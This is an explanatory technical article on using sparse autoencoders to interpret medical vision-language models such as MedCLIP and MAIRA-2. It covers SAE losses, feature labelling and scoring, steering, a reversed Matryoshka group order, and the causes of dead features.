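# Practical and methodological obstacles to interpreting medical vision-language models with sparse autoencoders

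## What does it mean to interpret a medical vision-language model with a sparse autoencoder?

A medical vision-language model is a neural network trained on medical images together with text, most often chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. Some of these models now draft reports, and the drafts contain important errors. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones as reporting findings that are not in the image, omitting real findings, and putting findings in the wrong place. The text of a report does not show where in the network an error arose.

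A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing a person could name, such as a pacemaker or fluid around a lung. They developed the method mainly on general language models and then applied it to medicine. In an early example, *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on a chest X-ray encoder and assembled whole radiology reports from the descriptions of the SAE's active features. Later studies covered mammograms, blood cells, CT and MRI, and the language models that write the reports. They found features that match clinical findings well, but they also repeatedly ran into the same problems: features that never activate, labels that are hard to check, and edits that change parts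 of a report they shouldn't. Most of these problems start at a particular step of the method.

### Matching models and report writers

A matching model has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers), and training adjusts both encoders until an image's vector lies close to the vector of text that describes it. MedCLIP does this for chest X-rays and Mammo-CLIP for mammograms. Such a model doesn't generate text, but a simple classifier can use its image vector to detect, say, a mass in the breast.

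A model that writes medical reports from images consists of an image encoder, a connector (or adapter) and a language model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as the general layout of multimodal language models, medical or not. The encoder and connector turn the image into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same form as those the language model uses for words and word fragments. The language model then processes visual and text tokens in one sequence and produces the report one token at a time. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) reports that MAIRA-2, Microsoft's chest X-ray model, turns each image into 1,369 visual tokens and has a language model with 32 layers and seven billion parameters. MAIRA-2 can take up to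 three images at once, along with an earlier report on the same patient.

### Why single units are hard to interpret

At every layer the network computes a vector for each token or image. This vector is the activation, and it is the raw material for everything that follows. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the layers share one running vector per token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

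$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and $\mathrm{MLP}$ is a block that transforms each token's vector separately. The term $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention block adds its output. Halfway up the network, the stream is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. In MAIRA-2, each token's stream vector has 4,096 entries.

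Interpreting 4,096 numbers one at a time, by looking for whatever makes each one large, mostly fails because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. This is called polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

The leading explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions by using directions that were not at right angles to one another. This overlap causes little interference as long as few features are present at once. Chest X-rays plausibly meet this condition, since any one image shows only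 a handful of the many possible diseases, devices and traces of surgery.

An SAE is meant to separate the features that a network has packed together. It also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, with more of the concept corresponding to a position further along that direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form (every feature is a direction) from a weak one (some features are). The strong form is doubtful because language models seem to place the days of the week on a circle and numbers in addition problems on a spiral. The weak form survives largely because hardly any evidence could refute it, and evidence for one concept at one layer of one model does not carry over to other concepts, layers or models. The survey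 finds that a large share of the literature simply assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools, including SAEs.

*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) pasted pairs of chest X-rays into opposite corners of a blank canvas and tested whether MedCLIP's vector for the composite was a weighted sum of the vectors for the two originals. Across 100,000 pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.97 (1 means the same direction), and the weights averaged 0.49 for each image. This is encouraging, though the weights varied widely from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The test also covers only how whole images combine, so it leaves open whether "pleural effusion" has a direction of its own.

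### The autoencoder itself

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ entries, and let the SAE have $m$ features, with $m$ larger than $d$. In the classic version, which Renzulli and colleagues use, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $z$ holds the activation strength of each feature, and column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of feature $i$. The $b$ terms are offsets that the SAE learns along with the matrices. Training minimises

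$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature activation strengths times a constant $\lambda$. Neither term uses clinical labels, so any meaning the features have comes from learning to reconstruct activations with a low sparsity penalty.

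In a toy example with invented numbers, activations have two entries and the SAE has three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$ for a pacemaker, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for an enlarged heart. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and the offsets are zero. For the activation $(2, 0.2)$, the encoder computes 2, about −0.83 and about −1.17. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives $(2, 0, 0)$, so only the pacemaker feature is active. The decoder returns $(2, 0)$, so the squared error is 0.04. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.2, and the total loss is 0.24.

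Suppose the SAE had instead given the pacemaker a strength of 1.95. The error rises slightly, but the penalty falls by more, so the loss drops to 0.2375. The penalty therefore pulls every strength below the value that minimizes the error, a bias known as shrinkage. Now suppose a pacemaker and an effusion appear together, each at strength 1. Their directions add up to about $(0.5, 0.87)$, the encoder assigns each of them only 0.5, and the copy is half the right length. If all three findings appear at strength 1, their directions cancel and the SAE detects none of them. Packing three features into two dimensions works only while most of them are off.

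Three numbers describe a trained SAE. The expansion factor is $m/d$, the size of the dictionary relative to the activation. L0 is the average number of features active on one input. Variance explained measures how good the copies are:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, so that 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than always answering with the mean. The SAE of Renzulli and colleagues has an expansion factor of 16 on a 512-entry vector, hence 8,192 features. About 0.2% of them are active on a given X-ray, which makes an L0 of roughly 16, and the variance explained is 0.98.

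An SAE can explain most of the variance in a network's embeddings even when the network has learned nothing, so a high figure is easy to over-read. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on CT and MRI embeddings and, as a control, on embeddings from a network with random weights. Variance explained for the control still reached 0.915 in the best configuration. The difference appeared only when they used the sparse features to recognise anatomy. The control scored between 0.61 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the trained network's own embeddings scored 0.91.

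Much of the later work on SAEs concerns how to enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE controls L0 only indirectly, through $\lambda$, and pays for it with shrinkage.
- A TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each input, setting the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that a complicated input can use more than $k$ features and a simple one fewer.
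- A Matryoshka SAE, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trains nested dictionaries at the same time, so that the first few features must rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set.

The Matryoshka design changes the loss itself. With nested sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m$, it becomes

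$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \|x - (W_{dec}^{1:m_j} z_{1:m_j} + b)\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is an extra term meant to revive features that have stopped activating. The purpose of the nesting is to protect general features. In a large ordinary dictionary, a feature for "medical device" tends to break up into narrow ones (feature splitting), or to fall silent exactly where a narrow one takes over (absorption). The early features of a Matryoshka SAE cannot leave that work to later ones. The price is a slightly worse reconstruction.

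### From activations to labels and edits

The first step is to run the medical model over a dataset and record its activations at one chosen point. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. For MAIRA-2, one study (the images plus all the text) averaged 3,358 tokens. Bouzid and colleagues discarded the fixed wording of the prompt and every visual token except the last of each image, which left 34.7 million activations for training the autoencoder. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used only 3,000 studies, chosen to include rare findings.

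The features a trained SAE produces have no labels. Researchers label them automatically by collecting inputs that strongly activate a feature and inputs that do not, then having a language model describe the difference in a phrase. Studies differ in what they give the model. Bouzid and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o only the text around each token, because they doubted its ability to interpret X-rays. Renzulli and colleagues gave MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, the images. Abdulaal and colleagues used the radiologists' reports on the images that activated the feature most.

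A label may be fluent and wrong, so the next step is to score it. In detection scoring, a language model receives the label and a set of new examples, and predicts for each one whether the feature is active. Suppose there are 200 examples, half of them truly active, and the model marks 110 as active, 90 of them correctly. Precision is the share of marked examples that are truly active, here 90/110, or 0.82. Recall is the share of truly active examples that the model marked, 90/100, or 0.90. F1 combines the two:

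$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which gives 0.86. For comparison, one MAIRA-2 feature with the label "Aortic tortuosity or calcification identified in chest imaging" scored 0.89. Random guessing on a balanced set gives 0.5, and marking everything as active already gives 0.67, so middling scores deserve suspicion. Renzulli and colleagues report plain accuracy instead (the share of all answers that are right), and their numbers do not line up directly with F1.

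Steering is the last step and the most demanding test of a label. If a feature really stands for pleural effusion, then pushing the activations along its direction should put an effusion into the report and change little else. Bouzid and colleagues did this in the simplest way, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha W_{dec,i}$$

with $\alpha$ at 10 to strengthen the concept and −10 to suppress it; the success was mixed. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues edit the feature strengths instead, setting harmful features to zero and doubling helpful ones. They decode the strengths before and after the edit and add only the difference to the stream. The detour has a reason: replacing the stream with the SAE's copy would also inject everything the SAE fails to reconstruct, and in their early trials that quickly spoiled the reports.

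### Where the autoencoder attaches

The kind of feature a sparse autoencoder learns depends on which activations it is trained on. Some studies use the whole-image embedding, which is one vector per image. Renzulli and colleagues use MedCLIP's embedding, and Abdulaal and colleagues use the summary vector of an X-ray encoder. Each feature then has a single strength for the whole image, which is easy to compare with a list of diagnoses but doesn't show where in the image the feature appears.

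*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) instead applied the SAE to image patches, using one vector for each position in Mammo-CLIP's final feature map. Nakka then laid heat maps of where each feature was active over the regions marked in the dataset. Judged by eye, seven of the ten features most associated with suspicious calcifications were active inside those regions, while the features for masses fitted poorly. But on Nakka's overlap score, where 1 is perfect, the four leading mass features reached about 0.3, and eight of the ten calcification features stayed below 0.2. *CytoSAE* (2025) applies the patch approach to more than 40,000 images of single blood cells.

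The remaining place to apply a sparse autoencoder is the residual stream of the language model in a report-generating model. An activation there belongs to one token and mixes information from the image, the prompt and the text so far. A feature can therefore represent a finding or a habit of style. One of MAIRA-2's better-scoring features, for example, concerns the use of the word "however". Because the stream leads directly to the output, it is the natural place for steering, although image-side edits can also affect the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) changed what the general-purpose model LLaVA wrote by editing features in the image encoder CLIP.

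| Study | Model | One activation per | Entries | Features | Expansion factor | SAE type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renzulli and colleagues | MedCLIP | image | 512 | 8,192 | 16 | ReLU |
| Nakka | Mammo-CLIP | image patch | 2,048 | 16,384 | 8 | ReLU |
| Bouzid and colleagues | MAIRA-2 | token | 4,096 | 16,384 | 4 | Matryoshka with BatchTopK |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | RadVLM | token | 4,096 | 32,768 | 8 | TopK |

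Each SAE covers a single layer. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) warn medical readers against mistaking one SAE's features for the model's whole line of reasoning. Covering more layers requires more SAEs, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained ten for RadVLM. *PSF-Med* (2026) avoids this training by applying an existing SAE from Google's general Gemma models to MedGemma.

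Before naming any feature, researchers choose a layer, a dictionary size, a sparsity level and a set of training tokens. To label and test the features, they also choose a labelling model, the examples it receives, a scoring method and a steering strength. Most of these choices have no agreed rule, and they are sometimes made for mundane reasons. Bouzid and colleagues found that an expansion factor of 16 gave the best reconstruction of MAIRA-2's activations, but they used 4, partly because every additional feature required more calls to the labelling model.

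## How many features of the radiology model MAIRA-2 could be explained?

Only a small share of MAIRA-2's features could be explained well. Bouzid and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained a sparse autoencoder on the model, then labelled and scored 16,299 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features. Only 288 (1.8%) had a detection score above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level the team treats as random guessing. On average, 256 features are active per token. If the well-labelled features are active about as often as the rest, only four or five of those 256 have a label that scores above 0.75.

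### The model and the study

MAIRA-2 writes the "findings" section of a chest X-ray report, where a radiologist describes what the images show. It can take a current frontal view, a side view and an earlier frontal view. It also reads the indication, which is the doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray. Its image encoder, RAD-DINO, was built for medical images. Its language model, Vicuna 7B, was originally a general-purpose chatbot. Bouzid and colleagues attached the autoencoder to the language model's residual stream at layer 15 of 32.

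MAIRA-2's features are harder to explain than those of a text-only language model. A labelling model can be given all of a text-only model's input, but GPT-4o, which labelled MAIRA-2's features, was not given the X-rays, and MAIRA-2's activations carry information from them. Radiology reports also name many diseases in order to rule them out. This makes it hard to tell from text alone whether a feature detects an effusion in the image or helps write the word "effusion", which appears even in "no pleural effusion".

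The team split the patients in half, using one half to write explanations and the other to score them. For each feature they chose 50 examples, half with the feature inactive and half from the top tenth of its activation strengths. Each example contained the text up to one token and the next 100 characters, with the token in double square brackets, a placeholder for each image and an activation level from 0 to 9. The team asked GPT-4o for the shortest explanation that fitted the pattern. For detection scoring, GPT-4o judged new examples one at a time.

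A label with an F1 below 0.5 can still be informative. Suppose 100 of 200 examples are active and the judge applies a narrow label so strictly that it marks only 30, all correctly. Precision is 1, recall is 0.3 and F1 is 0.46. If the judge instead marked all 200 as active, F1 would be 0.67. So some of the 7,500 features below 0.5 may have partly correct labels, while many of the roughly 8,500 between 0.5 and 0.75 may have labels that explain little. The 288 features are the easiest part of the distribution to interpret.

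### What the labels describe

Bouzid and colleagues chose 74 features for their steering experiments. They started with those scoring above 0.85 and added some lower-scoring ones that are often active. These features are therefore not a representative sample of the dictionary, but they show what a good result looks like.

| Group | Features | Examples, with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Devices and traces of surgery | 32 | surgical clips (0.96), thin drainage catheters (0.95), chest tubes placed or removed (0.94) |
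| Abnormal findings | 26 | one side of the diaphragm raised (0.97), signs of chronic obstructive lung disease (0.94), a twisted aorta (0.93) |
| Normal findings | 4 | clear lungs with no effusion or collapsed lung (0.87) |
| Change over time | 4 | disease changed since the earlier image (0.79) |
| Wording and format | 8 | "however" (0.88), "possible" or "possibly" (0.86) |

Many of these features are more specific than the categories researchers normally use to evaluate X-ray models. The CheXpert scheme has 14 labels, one of which covers all support devices. MAIRA-2's dictionary has separate features for a catheter tip described as lying in the middle of the large vein above the heart, for breathing tubes, and for reports that give a tube's exact distance from the point where the windpipe divides. The autoencoder learned these distinctions from the activations without being given them, which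 is the best evidence in the study that the method finds real structure.

The same list contains many near-duplicates. Two features concern an unfolded or tortuous aorta and a third concerns tortuosity or calcification. Two have almost identical labels about atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), and both score 0.88. Two describe a raised diaphragm, though one is active far more often than the other. At least three amount to "clear lungs". The 288 good labels must therefore cover fewer than 288 distinct concepts.

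Bouzid and colleagues suggest two causes, feature splitting and composition. In composition, the autoencoder learns one feature for a combination, such as a chest tube together with a collapsed lung, instead of a separate feature for each. The features may also differ in ways that GPT-4o's short labels leave out. Comparing the feature directions could help distinguish these explanations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, count two features as redundant when the cosine similarity of their directions exceeds 0.7. Microsoft has released the autoencoders, so anyone can run that comparison on the two atelectasis features.

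Poor labels tend to be vague. One feature that is active on most tokens is labelled "Detailed comparison with prior images highlighting interval changes", which would fit a large share of follow-up reports, and it scores 0.67. Another that is active almost everywhere scores 0.40. Some high-scoring labels are odd too. One, with an F1 of 0.86, combines comparison with earlier images and healed rib fractures, which may be one concept, two, or an accident of the examples.

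The strangest label, "Presence of double-bracketed image tags", had an F1 of 0.91, higher than nearly all the clinical labels. It is false as written, because the experimenters added the brackets to mark the token in question and MAIRA-2 never received them. The feature probably responds to the position of an image in the input.

### Is 1.8% low?

Bouzid and colleagues could not tell how their result compared with earlier ones, because most earlier studies scored only a selection of features or tested them on a selection of examples. Zhang and Wang's history of the field supports this, with one clear exception. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues scored all 4,096 features of an autoencoder and found most of them interpretable. A year later Templeton and colleagues scored a random sample from dictionaries of up to 34 million features. SAEBench, a standard benchmark for autoencoders on language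 models, scores 1,000 features that are not dead. *ScopeSAE* (2026) still scores only 100 features, drawn from a pool already filtered by activation strength and number of contexts. An average over such a pool leaves out the features most likely to have no good label.

The scoring rules differ as well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes SAEBench's procedure, in which a judge is shown 14 text snippets, four chosen because the feature is active in them and ten picked at random, and is scored on accuracy. Since a sparse feature is almost never active in a random snippet, a judge that always answers "inactive" gets about 10 out of 14, or 0.71. The same judge would get an F1 of zero on MAIRA-2's features, so a SAEBench average can't be meaningfully compared with the 288.

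Features of general language models looked more interpretable in a test with human judges. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people tried to spot the example that didn't belong in a set. A third of the features scored above 80%, and only one in seven scored below 30%. These scores are much better than MAIRA-2's, but they cover only 56 features. The task also uses no labels, so a labelling model's poor choice of words can't lower the scores.

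The closest medical comparisons don't supply the missing base rate either. Renzulli and colleagues found 21 distinct labels with detection accuracy above 70% in their MedCLIP autoencoder, against two for MedCLIP's raw embedding. About 30% of the autoencoder's features are dead, and the paper doesn't report how many features were tested, so we can't calculate a reliable percentage from the 21 labels. Wesp and colleagues come nearer to covering a whole dictionary. For each feature, they checked whether the ten CT or MRI images that activated it most showed the same organs more consistently than random images did. For one image encoder 3,682 features passed, and for another 3,577, roughly 45% of 8,192 in each case.

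The 45% figure uses a much lower bar than the 1.8%. A feature passes if its top images agree on anatomy somewhat better than chance, even if no one can say what the feature represents. Wesp and colleagues labeled only the 100 best features of each encoder. A second model, given five candidate descriptions for each feature, picked the right one for 70 features from one encoder and 83 from the other.

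Working with other report-writing models, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues kept about 500 of the 32,768 features at each layer, choosing those whose activity differed most between good and bad reports. They then switched these off one at a time and counted the errors in the resulting reports. This is a sensible way to find features worth editing, but they did not try to explain the features, so it gives no estimate of how many a person could understand.

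Even a reliable percentage would count every feature equally, regardless of how much it is used. Zhang and Wang measured how much of the total activation each feature supplies. Across the autoencoders they tested, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input. In most of the families they compared, the quarter of features with the largest share was harder to explain than the rest, although for GPT-2 Small it was slightly easier. MAIRA-2's two near-constant features, with scores of 0.40 and 0.67, fit the more common pattern. Weighting features by use could therefore lower MAIRA-2's yield below 1.8%.

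### Two problems in the published setup

Bouzid and colleagues chose the Matryoshka design, which Bussmann and colleagues developed to limit feature splitting and absorption, but ran it with the groups in the wrong order. They disclosed the mistake in an appendix.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* describes groups that increase in size, because only a small first group has to rely on general features. The groups in the MAIRA-2 autoencoder decrease in size instead, making up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16 of the dictionary. In increasing order, the nested dictionaries would have held 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. In the order used, the first held 8,192, twice the length of the activation vector, and the next ones 12,288, 14,336, 15,360 and 16,384. No small group had to reconstruct the activation alone, so there was little pressure to keep a general "medical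 device" feature instead of splitting it.

Wesp and colleagues used the right order and got broad features first and narrow ones last, as the design intends. Their smallest group had 128 of the 8,192 features. For one encoder, the typical feature in that group was active on about 40,000 images, compared with about 1,200 for the typical feature added at the last level. MAIRA-2's duplicates look like the kind of problem this arrangement is supposed to reduce, but without a corrected run for comparison, it isn't clear whether the reversal caused them.

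Bouzid and colleagues write that the mistake appears to have slightly reduced overall interpretability. They may well be right, and if so the error accounts for very little of the unexplained half, but they give no figure, and that one sentence is the only evidence. They promised to measure the error's effect on steering in a revision. Microsoft Research's *Model Card for MAIRA-2-SAE*, released with the autoencoders, still lists the group fractions with the largest first and has no results from a corrected run, so the released autoencoders probably contain the reversal.

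The other problem is that the autoencoder's size is reported inconsistently. The text gives an expansion factor of 4, but the hyperparameter table gives 8. The correct factor is 4, since every result has 16,384 features, which is four times 4,096. The team's conference poster also gives 4. The 8 probably comes from a different run, since Microsoft Research released autoencoders with factors of 2, 4 and 8, and did not label the largest one in full because it has 32,768 features. The error doesn't change any finding, but someone rebuilding the autoencoder from the table would get a dictionary twice the size of the one in the results.

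### Why so many features went unexplained

Bouzid and colleagues first suspect the labelling, but small adjustments to it didn't help much in their own trials. Giving GPT-4o the findings section as a stand-in for the image did not increase the number of interpretable features, perhaps because the text it already had often included part of the findings. OpenAI's o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in early tests. Changing how much text followed the token made only a slight difference.

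The team considers larger changes more promising. One is to use a labelling model that can read X-rays, though the team notes that few exist. Another is to use harder inactive examples. If the examples without the feature are ordinary reports, the label "tube placement" is enough to separate them from reports about one particular tube, so several different features end up with the same broad label. If the inactive examples also mentioned tubes, GPT-4o would have to identify which tube the feature represents. The team also proposes looking for "output" features, which affect what the model writes next and may have no obvious trigger in the preceding text. To label one, a researcher would have to change the feature and see how the report changes.

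The autoencoder may also be part of the problem. Bouzid and colleagues suggest that steering may often have failed because the autoencoder's features are poorly separated, through splitting, absorption or composition. Poor separation would also lower the labels' scores. If a feature combines a catheter, a type of patient and a turn of phrase, a short label can describe one of them accurately and still score badly. An obvious first test would be to retrain the autoencoder with the groups in the right order and keep the labelling procedure the same, so that only the autoencoder changes.

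Their last suggestion is that MAIRA-2 represents some concepts in a strongly non-linear way. An autoencoder can only add up straight directions. If the model stored disease severity along a curve, for example, the autoencoder would need several features to cover the curve, each active on one stretch of it. A better labelling model might describe some of those stretches, but it would not combine them into a single feature for severity.

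## Why do some features never activate and others almost always?

A labelling model has nothing to describe if a feature never activates, and it has few inactive examples for comparison if a feature activates on almost every input. In autoencoders trained on RadVLM, 64% to 85% of features never activate, depending on the layer. One feature in an autoencoder trained on MAIRA-2 is active on 99.3% of tokens.

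### How a feature dies

Training adjusts a feature's row of encoder weights and its column of decoder weights by following the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if a weight changed slightly. For feature $i$ with strength $z_i$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{enc,i}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}\,\mathbb{1}[z_i > 0]\,(x - b_{pre}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{dec,i}} = -2\,z_i\,(x - \hat{x})$$

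The symbol $\mathbb{1}[z_i > 0]$ equals 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it isn't, so both gradients are zero when $z_i = 0$. The feature then adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a slight change to its weights wouldn't change that. If this happens on every input, the weights stop changing and the feature stays inactive.

In a ReLU autoencoder, shrinkage from the sparsity penalty can push a weak feature below zero on all inputs. In a TopK autoencoder, a feature can die because it is never among the $k$ strongest. Suppose the toy autoencoder from earlier, with its pacemaker direction $(1, 0)$, also has a spare feature along $(0.9, 0.44)$ and allows only one active feature at a time. On the activation $(2, 0.2)$, the pacemaker feature scores 2 and the spare scores 1.89. The spare's strength is therefore set to zero, and training updates only the pacemaker feature's weights. After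 a few more inputs like this one, the pacemaker feature fits them better and outscores the spare by more.

An inactive feature can reactivate by chance, because the other weights keep changing, including the offset $b_{pre}$ that all features share. But nothing in the loss pushes it to reactivate.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that selection also favors tokens with long activation vectors, because a feature's score grows with the vector's length as well as with how closely the vector's direction matches the feature's. Under BatchTopK, these tokens can take up much of the batch's limit on active features, so features that match the content of ordinary tokens are rarely selected and never develop. MAIRA-2's autoencoder could have this problem because it uses BatchTopK. Bouzid and colleagues divided every activation by the same constant, 22.34, which preserves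 the relative lengths of the tokens' vectors.

### Bringing dead features back

The usual remedy is an extra loss term that gives silent features a gradient again. It dates from 2024, when OpenAI's researchers introduced it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. During training they count how many tokens have passed since each feature was last active, and flag it as dead once the count reaches a threshold. On each input they take the $k_{aux}$ dead features with the largest strengths and ask them to reconstruct what the active features missed:

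$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = \sum_{i \in D} z_i W_{dec,i}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

Here $D$ is the set of selected dead features. Typical settings are $k_{aux} = 512$ and $\alpha = 1/32$. The extra term adds about 10% to training compute.

In the toy example, the pacemaker feature reconstructs $(2, 0.2)$ as $(2, 0)$, which leaves an error of $(0, 0.2)$. The spare feature would contribute 1.89 times its direction, or about $(1.70, 0.83)$, which is far from that error. The gradient therefore turns the spare feature away from the pacemaker direction and toward $(0, 1)$. If it pointed along $(0, 1)$, it would reproduce the error exactly, and it could then be selected on inputs that no other feature fits well.

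Other remedies change a feature's initial weights or replace its weights after it dies. OpenAI's researchers begin training with each feature's encoder row parallel to its decoder column, so that the feature scores highest on inputs it can help reconstruct. Resampling gives dead features new weights at intervals, and the researchers do this four times per run for their ReLU baselines on GPT-2. For similar baselines on GPT-4, they instead raise the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5% of training.

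Without any of these measures, up to 90% of the features in OpenAI's tests died. With the auxiliary loss and the parallel start, a 16-million-feature autoencoder trained on GPT-4 had only 7% dead features. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier got 12 million live features out of 34 million. The standard recipe that Naihin and Stambler follow in 2026 still includes both of OpenAI's measures.

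A revived feature is not necessarily useful, because the auxiliary loss rewards any reduction in the leftover error, and some of that error may be noise.

### When a feature counts as dead

Every dead-feature rate depends on how long the researchers wait before they call a feature dead. OpenAI's threshold was 10 million tokens. Bouzid and colleagues used 100,000 for MAIRA-2. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, and its activations are spread evenly, the chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens in a row is

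$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

| Feature is active once in | Silent for 100,000 tokens | Silent for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 0.7% | practically never |
| 200,000 tokens | 61% | practically never |
| 2 million tokens | 95% | 0.7% |
| 20 million tokens | 99.5% | 61% |

A healthy feature that is active once in 200,000 tokens would thus look dead in most of MAIRA-2's windows and in none of OpenAI's.

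The short window makes sense because MAIRA-2's autoencoder was trained on 34.7 million activations, each seen once. With a threshold of 10 million tokens, the auxiliary loss could not have started until 29% of the way through training. A threshold of 100,000 tokens is reached after about 12 batches.

For rare diseases, assuming that activations are spread evenly across tokens underestimates the chance of a silent window, because the activations are concentrated in the studies of patients who have the disease. After filtering, an average MAIRA-2 study supplies about 219 tokens, so 100,000 tokens come from only 457 studies. Suppose a disease appears in one study in 1,000, and its feature is active on ten tokens of each such study. The formula gives a 1% chance that the feature never activates in a 100,000-token window. But if the tokens from one study stay together in the training order, the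 chance is 63%, which is the probability that 457 studies in a row are free of the disease. Thoroughly shuffling tokens across studies would bring it back to 1%.

Flagging a live feature as dead can damage it. The auxiliary loss gradually pulls the feature toward whatever the active features leave out on unrelated X-rays, and resampling would overwrite it. Under the auxiliary loss, a feature for a rare disease could drift away from its meaning between one patient with that disease and the next. This risk follows from how the loss works, but nobody has measured how often it happened in MAIRA-2.

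One way to avoid this problem is to count activations over the whole dataset. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which studies astronomy and computer science abstracts, calls a feature dead only if it did not activate at all during the last full pass through the data. This count can't miss a finding because of where it falls in the data order. Only the sparsest autoencoders, with 16 features active per abstract, had dead features, and all of these were active again by the end of training.

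### Dead features in medical autoencoders

The three chest X-ray autoencoders with usable figures differ enormously.

| Model | Features | Active per input | Average activations per feature, one pass through the data | Features never or too rarely active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 8,192 | about 16 | about 400 | 30% |
| MAIRA-2 | 16,384 | 256 | about 540,000 | at most 0.5% |
| RadVLM | 32,768 | 64 | at most 3,000 | 64% to 85% |

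The MAIRA-2 figure is an upper limit because some of the features it counts may be rare rather than dead. It comes from the 85 features that Bouzid and colleagues could not label because a sample of 500,000 tokens contained too few examples of them.

For MedCLIP, Renzulli and colleagues report that 30% of features are dead and that variance explained is 0.98. Dead features contribute nothing to any reconstruction, so deleting all 2,460 or so would leave the 0.98 unchanged. Variance explained therefore doesn't measure how much of a dictionary is in use.

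Renzulli and colleagues suggest that inactive features may reflect a tension between capacity and sparsity and need not be a failure. On this view, MedCLIP's 512-entry vectors hold fewer separable features than the dictionary has room for, so the rest go unused. This is plausible, since the 5,700 or so active features already outnumber the entries eleven to one. But the training loss they describe has only reconstruction and sparsity terms, with nothing to revive an inactive feature, so the number of inactive features can't show whether they are surplus or got stuck early in training. OpenAI's researchers found that inactive features made reconstruction substantially worse in their tests, which suggests that the lost capacity was needed there. Retraining the MedCLIP autoencoder with an auxiliary loss to revive inactive features would help to test the surplus explanation. It would look right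 if the revived features improved neither the reconstruction nor the match with clinical findings.

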